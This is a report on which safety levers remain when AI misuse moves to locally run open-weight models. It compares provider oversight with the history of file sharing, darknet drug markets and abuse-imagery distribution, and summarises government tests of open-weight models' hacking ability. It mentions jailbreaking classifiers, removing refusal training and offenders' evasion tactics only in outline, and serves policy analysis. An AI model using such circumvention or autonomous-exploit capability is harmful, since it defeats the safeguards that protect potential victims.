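# Which safety levers remain when harmful AI use moves to decentralized networks

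## What provider oversight does and what ends when a model runs locally

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that uses them to turn a request into text, code, images or video. Most users don't have a copy of the weights. They send their requests over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own machines and can see what they ask. Provider oversight means what such a company can do about misuse: identify users, refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts, and update or withdraw the model.

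Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. A model is local when someone runs it on hardware they control, where no provider can see how they use it. Most provider oversight then ends, and reducing harm depends on other levers. A lever is any point at which a developer, a company or a state can make harmful use harder, rarer or less damaging.

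Three older trades lost their points of control in a similar way: unlicensed copying of music and films; drug sales on darknet markets, which buyers can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor and where they usually pay in cryptocurrency; and the circulation of images and videos of child sexual abuse (CSAM). Commercial sellers, who depend on payment, advertising and a findable address, gave way in part to exchange between users. In peer-to-peer exchange, files pass directly between users' computers without being held on a central server. Researchers have measured the effects of enforcement in these trades, and their results bear on which levers remain for AI.

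### How a company handles misuse of a model it serves

Oversight starts with the account. The US company Anthropic requires individuals to show a physical government photo ID, and sometimes to take a live selfie, for a few uses of its Claude models (*Identity verification on Claude*). Organizations must give a legal name, an address and a registration number. Anthropic advises customers who build apps on Claude to consider requiring their users to sign up. It also invites these customers to send a scrambled ID for each user, so that it can trace violations more precisely to individual users.

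Refusal training happens before any of these users run the model. As Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the process, a policy team writes down what the model may and may not do, outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety check the policy for gaps, and the findings go to the staff who train the model. The model learns to decline requests for malicious code or fraudulent content. The result of this training is stored in the weights and copied with them, while everything else in the sequence happens on the company's machines or in its offices.

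Filters on input and output are programs separate from the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are AI systems that read a conversation as it proceeds and flag particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply, or stop the reply. For uploaded images, it also uses hash matching, which recognizes a known file by a short fingerprint computed from it.

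Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and users can trick them with unusual prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that with this wide safety margin, a user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches something harmless. The margin also blocks some of customers' legitimate work.

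Monitoring detects misuse that no single request reveals. One of Anthropic's methods summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries for a whole account, which reveals an automated propaganda operation even if every message in it looks ordinary. Such monitoring requires the provider to keep records. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, including data from organizations it had previously promised no retention. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that the change caused real problems with customers.

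Providers ban accounts based on what their filters and monitoring find. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the same period it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for material not yet in any database produced another 2,018. It is hard to tell from these counts how much harm enforcement prevented, because some bans were for breaches of commercial terms or use from unsupported countries, and a banned person may try to return under another name.

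A company can also change a model or switch it off after release, and Anthropic did both with Fable 5 within a month. The model went on general release on June 9, 2026. On June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic disputed the order, arguing that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but complied. Because it could not check nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1 after training a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding.

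### What ends when users hold the weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served to the public. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

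The other steps also fail. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. A download creates no lasting account, so the developer cannot verify or ban users. The prompts never leave the user's machine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correction works only where people choose to install it. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote the framework with the safety organization Concordia AI. Only refusal training comes with the file, and users can often remove it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills and concludes that release permanently forfeits these means of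 oversight.

Many people want a local model for these reasons. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites researchers who use local models to anonymize radiology reports, and lawyers who fear that their clients' communications could lose confidentiality if a cloud provider logs them. A measure that let providers see every prompt again would also remove this benefit.

Some arrangements fall between a developer's own service and a private machine, and in these someone other than the developer holds some of the oversight powers. The division of labour in the table is based largely on Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub.

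| Step | Developer's own service | Open-weight model on a cloud company's service | Paid app built on an open-weight model | Copy on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Developer can check identity | Cloud company can check identity | App seller can check identity | None |
| Refusal training | In force; developer can strengthen it | In force unless someone has removed it | In force unless the seller picks a version without it | User can remove it or download a version without it |
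| Filters | Developer runs them | Cloud company can run them | App seller can run them | User decides |
| Monitoring | Developer, within its privacy terms | Cloud company, within its privacy terms | App seller | None |
| Bans | Developer closes the account | Cloud company closes the account; user can try another host | App seller closes the account; user can try another app | None |
| Updates | Reach all users at once | Depend on the cloud company | Depend on the seller | Depend on the user |
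| Withdrawal | Ends all access | Ends access through that company | Ends access through that app | Impossible |

The two middle columns record what a company can do, not whether it is willing to do it. A seller whose customers pay for forbidden material has a financial reason to leave the filters off. Model repositories, which are websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai that store and catalogue models for download, are not in the table because in that role they don't run models for users. They can delist a model or suspend the person who uploaded it. Partnership on AI notes that this enforcement relies on logins, so it works better against uploaders than downloaders.

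### Decentralization as a matter of degree

"Decentralized" AI covers every column of the table after the first, including some arrangements that are hardly decentralized. An open-weight model in a large company's data centre, for example, has an operator with an address, customers and a reputation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum with one critical boundary, the point at which the public can download the weights. Past that point the developer no longer controls the model, though other people may still have some control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can run published weights on their own computers or in cloud accounts. Someone who rents a bare machine and installs a model on it falls between the second and fourth columns, because the cloud company knows its customer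 but does not operate the model.

Hardware limits how far along this range a given model can move. A model's weights take up roughly as many bytes of memory as the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 120 billion parameters needs about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, far more than a home computer has, and about 45 gigabytes at 3 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, reduces quality somewhat. Sokhansanj reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that needs several data-centre servers in its full form, ran on high-end consumer hardware after quantization. Some designs use only part of the model for any one input, so the rest can be kept in cheap ordinary memory.

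The largest models still require substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they add that ordinary users don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because one capable team can do it and publish the result. Skill is therefore a weak barrier, though each user still needs access to a machine that can run the model.

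Providers of closed models do not always have a full view of how they are used. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow warning signal, without the prompts or answers. Anthropic announced a scheme soon afterwards that lets business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the automated warnings go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. Anthropic still runs the model and can switch it off, but the customers being monitored now do part of the monitoring themselves.

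File-sharing networks were uneven in the same way. Gnutella, a network of the early 2000s, had no central server or index, yet a tiny fraction of its machines supplied most of the files because most users downloaded without sharing anything. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues judged Gnutella largely centralized in practice. The few machines that supplied most of the files were promising targets for enforcement.

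### What a sharing network needs

Biddle and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, asked whether anything could stop the copying of digital goods. They used "the darknet" to mean all the networks and technologies through which people share copies, including discs that friends hand to each other. "Sharing network" is a safer name for any such set of people and machines, because "darknet" could be confused with darknet markets.

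They made three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will get hold of any widely distributed object in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
3. High-bandwidth channels connect the users.

Copy protection therefore always leaks, since one expert who breaks it can supply everybody else. Open weights have no such protection to break, because the developer releases them in copyable form. The engineers exclude military, industrial and personal secrets from this argument, because their owners do not distribute them widely. Closed weights belong with these secrets until they leak, since customers receive the model's answers but not the file.

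To work well, a sharing network also needs five pieces of infrastructure, and each has a counterpart for model weights.

| Need | Music around 2002 | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| A way for objects to enter | Copying tracks from a CD | The developer's release, a leak, or the upload of a modified version |
| Transmission | Internet connections, discs passed by hand | Download from a repository or from another user |
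| Devices that can use the object | Almost any home computer | Computers with enough memory and processing power |
| Search | Web search engines, the index of a file-sharing service | Catalogues of model repositories |
| Storage | Users' hard disks | Mirror copies on other sites and on private disks |

Biddle and colleagues argued that most enforcement tries to deprive the network of one of the five things it needs. Copy protection tries to stop files from entering. Lawsuits had mainly targeted search and, to a lesser extent, transmission. A proposal then before the US Congress targeted devices by requiring manufacturers to build detectors for hidden copyright marks into players and computers. The engineers thought that law could disable only one of the five, the searchable index open to all, because a lawyer can use it like anyone else to find the machine that offers a file. They predicted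 that without the index, people would go back to sharing within circles of friends, with a poorer choice of files and almost no risk of detection.

The scheme fits model weights, with two differences. First, devices are a more promising target than they were for music, at least for the largest models, because few computers can run them, while any computer could play a song. Second, an unlicensed copy of a song harms the record company as soon as it is made, whereas a copied model harms nobody until someone uses it. By then the user no longer needs the catalogue, the download site or the mirror, so closing all three would keep out newcomers but leave every existing copy working.

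Safety measures can also target three things outside the five needs: money, users, and the point where harm reaches other people. An app seller or a site funded by advertising needs banks, card networks and advertisers, although a person with a free copy at home does not. Police can identify and prosecute users, and other services can warn them or offer them help. Measures at the point where harm reaches other people work the same way whether the model ran in a data centre or on a home computer. A social media platform can stop the spread of a fabricated sexual image without knowing which model made it, and a company that makes DNA to order can check a requested sequence for danger regardless of who or what designed it.

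## How file sharing, drug sales and abuse imagery moved from sellers to peers

### File sharing

Before the mid-1990s, people copied music and software onto cassettes and floppy disks and gave them to friends by hand or by post. This exchange was slow and unsearchable, but as Biddle and colleagues note, it never came under serious legal threat. The first online form was more centralized than what it replaced. By 1998 the internet had become mainstream, disks had become cheap, and the MP3 format could shrink a song to a twelfth of its size. These changes, rather than enforcement, led people to put large collections on web servers, where anyone could find them with a search engine.

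*Resistant protocols*, a history of file-sharing technology, reports that David Weekly's personal website at Stanford, which hosted songs, accounted for 80% of the university's outgoing traffic in 1997. He took the songs down when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked, and dozens of other site owners did the same. Later designs split up the work that each site's server had done alone.

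| Design | Where the files were | Where users searched |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 servers | On the server | Web search engines |
| Link-only sites | On other people's servers | The site's list of links |
| Napster | On users' computers | Napster's central index |
| OpenNap | On users' computers | Index servers that anyone could set up |
| Gnutella | On users' computers | Other users' computers, which passed the query along |
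| Kazaa | On users' computers | "Supernodes", the faster of the users' machines |
| BitTorrent | On users' computers | Separate websites such as The Pirate Bay |

Links went dead whenever a server removed its songs, which Shawn Fanning said inspired him to create Napster, released in 1999. Each user's program sent Napster's servers a list of the songs on that user's disk. When someone searched, the servers returned only files whose owners were online, and the song then travelled directly from one computer to the other. This central index made Napster far more useful than a page of links, but it also gave the courts something they could order the company to restrict. A court first ordered Napster to block certain searches, such as "Metallica", and then to police the network for all copyrighted songs. Biddle and colleagues observed that the number of users fell as the library shrank. People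 who left took their files with them, which shrank the library further.

Napster went bankrupt. Many of its users turned to OpenNap servers, but the RIAA targeted the popular ones, and the number of users fell by 80% in less than six months.

Gnutella had no central index to shut down. A user's program needed the address of only one or a few participating computers to reach, in principle, all the others. No company ran the network, and anyone could write software for it. The early version was inefficient, scaled poorly and in practice depended on a few machines. Kazaa used a mixed design, in which the program promoted users with fast connections to supernodes that handled searches for the rest. Courts could still act against the companies behind such programs. An Australian court held that Kazaa could have built a filter into its users' software, and the US Supreme Court ruled that companies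 were liable if they induced their users to infringe copyright.

BitTorrent took over around 2005. Its software cuts a file into pieces that downloaders pass to each other, so a popular file arrives faster. The software had no search function, and its creator, Bram Cohen, condemned infringement, which left the film industry with a weak case against him. Lawyers instead targeted the search sites and the trackers, the servers that tell a downloader who else has the file. The Pirate Bay responded by giving up its own tracker and listing several that other people ran. Later it replaced its torrent files with short identifiers that a program can look up through other users' computers. But people still searched on a central website, and torrents still listed central trackers because they made downloads a bit faster. The designers wanted to make each remaining central part hard to attack, and *Resistant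 protocols* says that "full decentralization was rarely the goal".

Much of the audience later moved to licensed and unlicensed streaming sites, which play music and films from central servers. Users don't have to install software, share files or wait for a download to finish.

### Drug sales

In the early 2000s, ordinary websites sold prescription medicines without a prescription, and new substances under labels such as "plant food" and "research chemicals" (*Online Illicit Drug Distribution in the Thai Language on X*). Silk Road, which opened in 2011, could sell clearly illegal drugs because Tor hid the location of both the site and its visitors, and customers paid in Bitcoin. It was still a central market, with one operator and one catalogue. Christin's *Traveling the Silk Road* examined more than 24,400 items on the site and found that they were overwhelmingly drugs.

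The US government closed the drug market Silk Road in 2013, and its successors used the same design. *Darknet markets*, from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), puts the average life of a darknet market between 2010 and 2023 at one year and four months. Police or hackers brought down some markets. Others closed voluntarily or in an exit scam, in which the operators disappear with customers' money. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* tracked users' Bitcoin payments after 24 unexpected closures. Most users who moved went to a single market that was already open, usually the one with the most trade.

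Darknet markets have become smaller and more numerous since police dismantled Hydra, a very large one, in April 2022. Even so, UNODC reports that one market, Abacus, came to control more than 70% of Bitcoin-based darknet market sales before it ended in an exit scam in July 2025. A new market, BlackOps, opened that month. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), it had nearly 42,000 listings immediately and nearly 64,000 by the end of November. Trade that moves from one central market to another has not become peer-to-peer.

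Retail buyers have been leaving darknet markets for social media and messaging apps. UNODC's *Darknet sales* puts darknet sales at around $2.5 billion in 2025 and finds signs that retail purchases through social media now clearly exceed those on the dark web. Wholesale deals, those above $1,000, may already be worth more than retail sales on the darknet markets. In *Consumption patterns before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of patients in inpatient drug detoxification, 25% said in 2021 that they had at some time ordered illicit drugs through a messaging app, and 9.1% on the darknet.

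The cause of this shift is less clear than its direction. In *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs attributes it to police pressure, which it believes has driven users to sellers' own shops and to Telegram. That may be true of experienced darknet customers, but it fits poorly with the 109 British secondary school students in *Platforms, risk perceptions, and reporting* who had bought drugs through social media. Snapchat was their most common app for arranging delivery, and 68% had paid cash. Many of them had probably never used a darknet market, and Snapchat may have appealed to them simply because it was already on their phones.

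### OpenBazaar, a market with no operator

Darknet markets have servers that police can seize and operators who can run off with the money. If those were the main obstacles to the trade, a market with neither should have done well. Developers conceived OpenBazaar, first called DarkMarket, in 2014 in response to the closure of Silk Road, but soon presented it as a general marketplace. Each participant ran a program that stored listings and passed them to others. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency, either directly to the seller or through a moderator, another user who held the payment and settled disputes, usually for a small fee.

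In *Open Market or Ghost Town?*, Arps and Christin measured activity on this network between June 25, 2018 and September 3, 2019. On most days, their program ran every two to four hours. It collected the addresses of other computers from each one it could reach until no new ones turned up, then downloaded all the listings and reviews. It found 6,651 participants over the 14 months. Only about 80 were online on a typical day, and more than half appeared for a day or less. In total, 1,421 offered something for sale, and 167 of those had at least one recorded sale.

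The program could not detect payments, so Arps and Christin counted each review as one sale at the listed price, for a total of $217,000 over the whole period. One seller accounted for 60% of that, including three reviews of a kilogram of cocaine priced at more than $36,000. The seller's reviews were all highly positive, close together in time, and almost certainly fake. Without that seller, the total was about $86,000, or roughly $6,000 a month. OpenBazaar had 24,379 distinct listings, almost exactly as many as Christin had examined on Silk Road, whose sales reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Most OpenBazaar listings were for legal goods, but drugs made up more than three quarters of the recorded sales.

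The $86,000 is a minimum because buyers did not have to leave reviews. Only an enormous undercount would change the result, though. Even if just one buyer in a hundred had left a review, sales would still have been under $9 million.

It is harder to say what OpenBazaar's failure proves about decentralization. Its standard search engine left out drugs, so buyers who wanted them had to add another one by hand. The default setup also exposed each user's internet address, and 173 of the 980 participants who used Tor had revealed an ordinary address at some point. Better software could have fixed these faults, and Arps and Christin do not say whether poor software or a lack of demand explains the failure. Other problems came from having no operator. Nobody could expel the seller with the fake reviews, and a listing vanished about a week after its seller was last online.

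Investors had put $9.25 million into OB1, the company that developed the OpenBazaar software, and CoinDesk's *OpenBazaar Co-Founder Explains Why Web 3's Answer to eBay Folded Its Tents* reports that OB1 had spent nearly all of it. The marketplace closed in January 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Money Reimagined* (2021).

### Direct trade between people who met on a market

Buyers and sellers can more simply avoid an operator by meeting on a market and then dealing with each other directly. Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, looked for such dealings in 31 million Bitcoin transactions around 40 darknet markets between June 2011 and January 2021. These were payments between users and markets or between two users of the same market. The company Chainalysis had grouped the Bitcoin addresses into more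 than 16 million users.

Users sent $3.8 billion to the markets and $30 billion to each other. The data don't show what any payment was for, so the $30 billion is not a measure of hidden drug sales. Two customers of the same market may have paid each other for something else.

Stable pairs, meaning users who kept transacting with each other over time, give better evidence. Nadini and colleagues used a statistical model to identify 137,667 of them among 7.85 million pairs. These stable pairs involved 106,648 users and $1.5 billion. The researchers assumed that a pair had met on a market if both members had used it before they first paid each other. About 37,000 users had formed a stable pair that met this condition, and their direct trade came to about $417 million. These pairs also exchanged more than other stable pairs, with a median of $2,212 against $1,379.

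The dataset includes 33 market closures. Before a closure, pairs of traders without a stable relationship traded ten times as much around the market as stable pairs did. Within a few weeks they traded less than the stable pairs, because most of their trade had stopped while trade between stable pairs declined only slowly. Closing a market therefore ends much casual trade but leaves most established relationships intact.

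These relationships do not replace markets, because fewer strangers would find each other without them. Users in stable pairs had been active on markets for a median of 41 days, compared with one day for everyone else, and larger markets produced more of the new pairs. Police action can also disrupt direct trade. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) found that the network of trade between sellers shrank markedly after Operation Bayonet, a large police action in 2017, and recovered only in 2019 and 2020.

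### Abuse imagery

Paid websites once played a large part in circulating abuse imagery. The European Financial Coalition (2010), a group of police, companies and civil society organizations, reported that it could identify significantly fewer active commercial sites. Card companies had campaigned against such sites, and most offenders knew that a card payment could identify them. Meanwhile, offenders could get the same material free on Gnutella, eDonkey and other public file-sharing networks. New images became valuable because offenders could trade them for access to others.

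Estimates from the mid-2010s put the share of abuse imagery exchanged through commercial channels at between 7.5% and 24%, with the rest swapped or given away. The share is uncertain partly because, as the European Financial Coalition noted in its 2015 update, there was no globally agreed definition of commercial child sexual exploitation. The Coalition had already warned in its 2010 assessment that gaps in the data and differences in method made accurate analysis problematic. Counting websites can also give a different answer from counting files, and a fall in the number of paid sites that investigators can find may mean that sellers have become better at hiding.

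It is hard to draw a line between selling and sharing. Kidflix, a streaming site on Tor that police took down in 2025, had more than 1.8 million registered users, who could pay for full access in cryptocurrency or earn it by uploading, rating or commenting on videos. Europol also reports that many sites advertising abuse imagery for sale take the money and deliver nothing, so counting them would overstate the trade. The old estimates support the view that most exchange was unpaid at the time, but they don't show today's share, and Europol now describes a significant shift back towards selling.

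Tor let people visit forums without revealing their IP addresses, but most of the files these forums offer are stored elsewhere. *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Barker, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Project Arachnid, a Canadian system that searches for such material so that it can be removed. Since 2017, the system has found more than 2.85 million images and videos on Tor sites themselves, and 29.9 million, some confirmed and some suspected, on ordinary file-hosting services that Tor sites linked to. The paper also cites a study of one forum in which 94% of the members, almost 91,000 people, had tried to download material through links posted there.

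These figures show that the anonymous part of the system depends heavily on companies with ordinary web addresses. They do not measure how much of the whole trade goes through file hosts, because Project Arachnid cannot monitor most large social media platforms. The French telecommunications company Free ran a file host that held nearly half the material Project Arachnid detected between 2018 and 2020. Within days of public criticism, Free deleted the reported files and limited uploads to its own internet customers.

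More recently, groups for abuse imagery have formed in messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, where the company that runs the app cannot read the messages. Europol reports that the number of these group chats keeps growing. They attract people who lack the skill or the will to use the dark web, and many screen new members to keep the police out.

### Whether enforcement makes a trade more decentralized

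File sharing up to about 2005 fits the claim well. Lawyers targeted servers and then indexes, and each time programmers spread the targeted part across more machines. *Open Secrecy*, a sociological study of darknet trade, makes the related argument that legal pressure was central to the innovations that let illegal drug sellers trade in an orderly way.

The later history fits the shift from sellers to peers less well. When a darknet market closes, its buyers usually move to the largest one left. Retail drug sales have moved to apps that large companies run, and abuse imagery is stored on commercial file hosts. OpenBazaar, the most decentralized option any of these trades had, attracted almost no business.

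Decentralization is one of several ways to escape enforcement. A hidden server, a negligent hosting company or an encrypted group chat can also protect users, and each is easier to use than a network without an operator. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that enforcement moves people to services whose operators can't see the trade, won't act against it or are hard to find. Even this is hard to prove from history alone, because broadband and smartphones spread during the same years and there is no country without enforcement to compare against.

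Central services also have advantages unrelated to the police. A search of one central index covers everything at once, while a query passed between users takes longer and may miss files. The largest collection attracts the most people, who then enlarge it. Peer-to-peer networks rely on users to give up bandwidth for strangers, and users who share copyrighted files risk lawsuits.

Trust matters most where buyers can't inspect the goods. A darknet market can provide it by holding a buyer's payment until the drugs arrive, publishing reviews and expelling cheats. But the control over money and accounts that this requires also lets the operator shut the market and keep customers' money, which is called an exit scam. Customers have repeatedly lost money this way, yet most of those who kept buying have moved to another central market. Buyers who have found a reliable seller need the market less,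 so they can keep trading with that seller after the market closes.

### What carries over to AI

Central services are likely to appeal to AI users too. Running a capable model at home takes suitable hardware and some patience, while using the same model without filters on a website takes neither. Many people who want forbidden output will probably choose the website, which has an operator and often a payment system.

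Even people who use local models may depend on others. Europol describes a 28-year-old man who sold subscriptions to AI-generated abuse imagery and to a community of about 1,500 members. The members exchanged advice on using the technology and avoiding detection. Such communities need a place to meet, and police eventually found this community.

File sharing and AI models differ most in how often a user has to return to the network. A file-sharer who wants a new song must go back, find someone who has it and reveal an internet address again. Each return is another chance for investigators to observe the user or for a site closure to disrupt the download. A model needs to be downloaded only once, and can then produce any number of new texts, images or programs without further use of the network. Monitoring the network would therefore catch at most that one download, which is legal for most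 open-weight models and looks the same whatever the user intends. Europol reports that offenders often make synthetic abuse imagery with offline models trained on real abuse material. Those who train such models must still obtain that material, but they don't have to return for each new image.

This independence has limits. Better models appear every few months, and people who want them must download again. Users also look for modified versions and for help when something doesn't work. Unlike someone who keeps everything on a private machine, a person who sells the output or swaps it for other files has to return to a network, where they are as exposed as any other trader.

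Distribution is also easier for models than it was for music. Most people who shared songs on Gnutella were breaking the law, and fear of lawsuits made fewer people willing to share. Open-weight developers publish their models lawfully on fast central repositories, so nobody has to take a legal risk to supply them, and there has been little reason to build a decentralized network for model weights. If the law barred a popular model from these repositories, the history of MP3 sites suggests that copies would soon appear elsewhere, probably first on other websites and later on peer-to-peer networks.

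The need for trust only partly carries over to AI models. A drug buyer relies on the seller with every order, but someone who downloads a model can try it at home and keep it if it works. They don't need a lasting relationship with the supplier or a market to hold the money.

Drugs also have to reach the buyer. Among the British students who had bought them through social media, 49% had collected drugs at an arranged place and 13% had received them by post, so even a sale in an encrypted chat led to a meeting or a parcel. A local model's output appears on the user's own screen. If the harm is an image, a fraudulent message or malicious code, there is no parcel to intercept, and the first outsider able to notice it may be the victim or the platform that carries it. Making a physical weapon is different because the user still has to get materials and equipment from someone.

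## How much harmful AI use has moved to local models

People who want to misuse AI have little reason to run a model themselves unless the models they can download are good enough for the task. Researchers have measured how good these models are most carefully for hacking, where success is easy to check because a model either breaks into a test network or does not. It is much harder to measure how many people misuse local models, because most records of misuse come from companies that serve models and see only their own customers.

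### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography, website security and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 called for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt.

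GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Most models made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then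 stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The overall figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

The open-weight models were cheaper. A full run on the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. UK AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ. Someone running a model locally pays for a machine and electricity instead. A run's cost depends on how many tokens it uses, not on whether it succeeds, and V4-Pro's $1.19 attack stopped earlier.

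UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. A model may stall on a range because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job, and the results don't show which. The ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. The study covered only hacking, so its results don't carry over to other dangerous abilities.

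CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

The lag in general ability depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so lags measured on public tests may be too short.

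### Whether an open-weight model caught up with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected defenders. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones. If the gap of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August 7 and November 7, 2026.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, with the weights to follow by July 27. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes its results on The Last Ones. The table compares them with those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

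| Model | Weights | Released or announced | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models when Kimi K3 came out | Closed | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

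Kimi K3 got slightly further than Opus 4.6, a model five months older, which fits the measured gap, but it did not match Mythos Preview. The institutes also tested whether it could write exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 on average. The security company Irregular reported a similar result in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed successes on the harder set of challenges.

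The next candidate, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, came within the predicted window. Z.AI announced it on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. The release came less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

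In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warning about open ones, but other tests also found that GLM-5.3 could carry out serious attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on browser versions that didn't yet have them, for roughly $1,000 each. Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for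 an openly available model.

Epoch AI's figures don't show exactly when the closed models that GLM-5.3 matched were released. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so that would mean January or February, before Mythos Preview. But on October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the same gap as a comparison with models from six to seven months ago, which would mean March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The prediction was therefore approximately right. An open-weight model with the same kind of ability appeared on time, but these results don't establish that it was as good as Mythos Preview, which would require testing both models on the same tasks with the same token limits.

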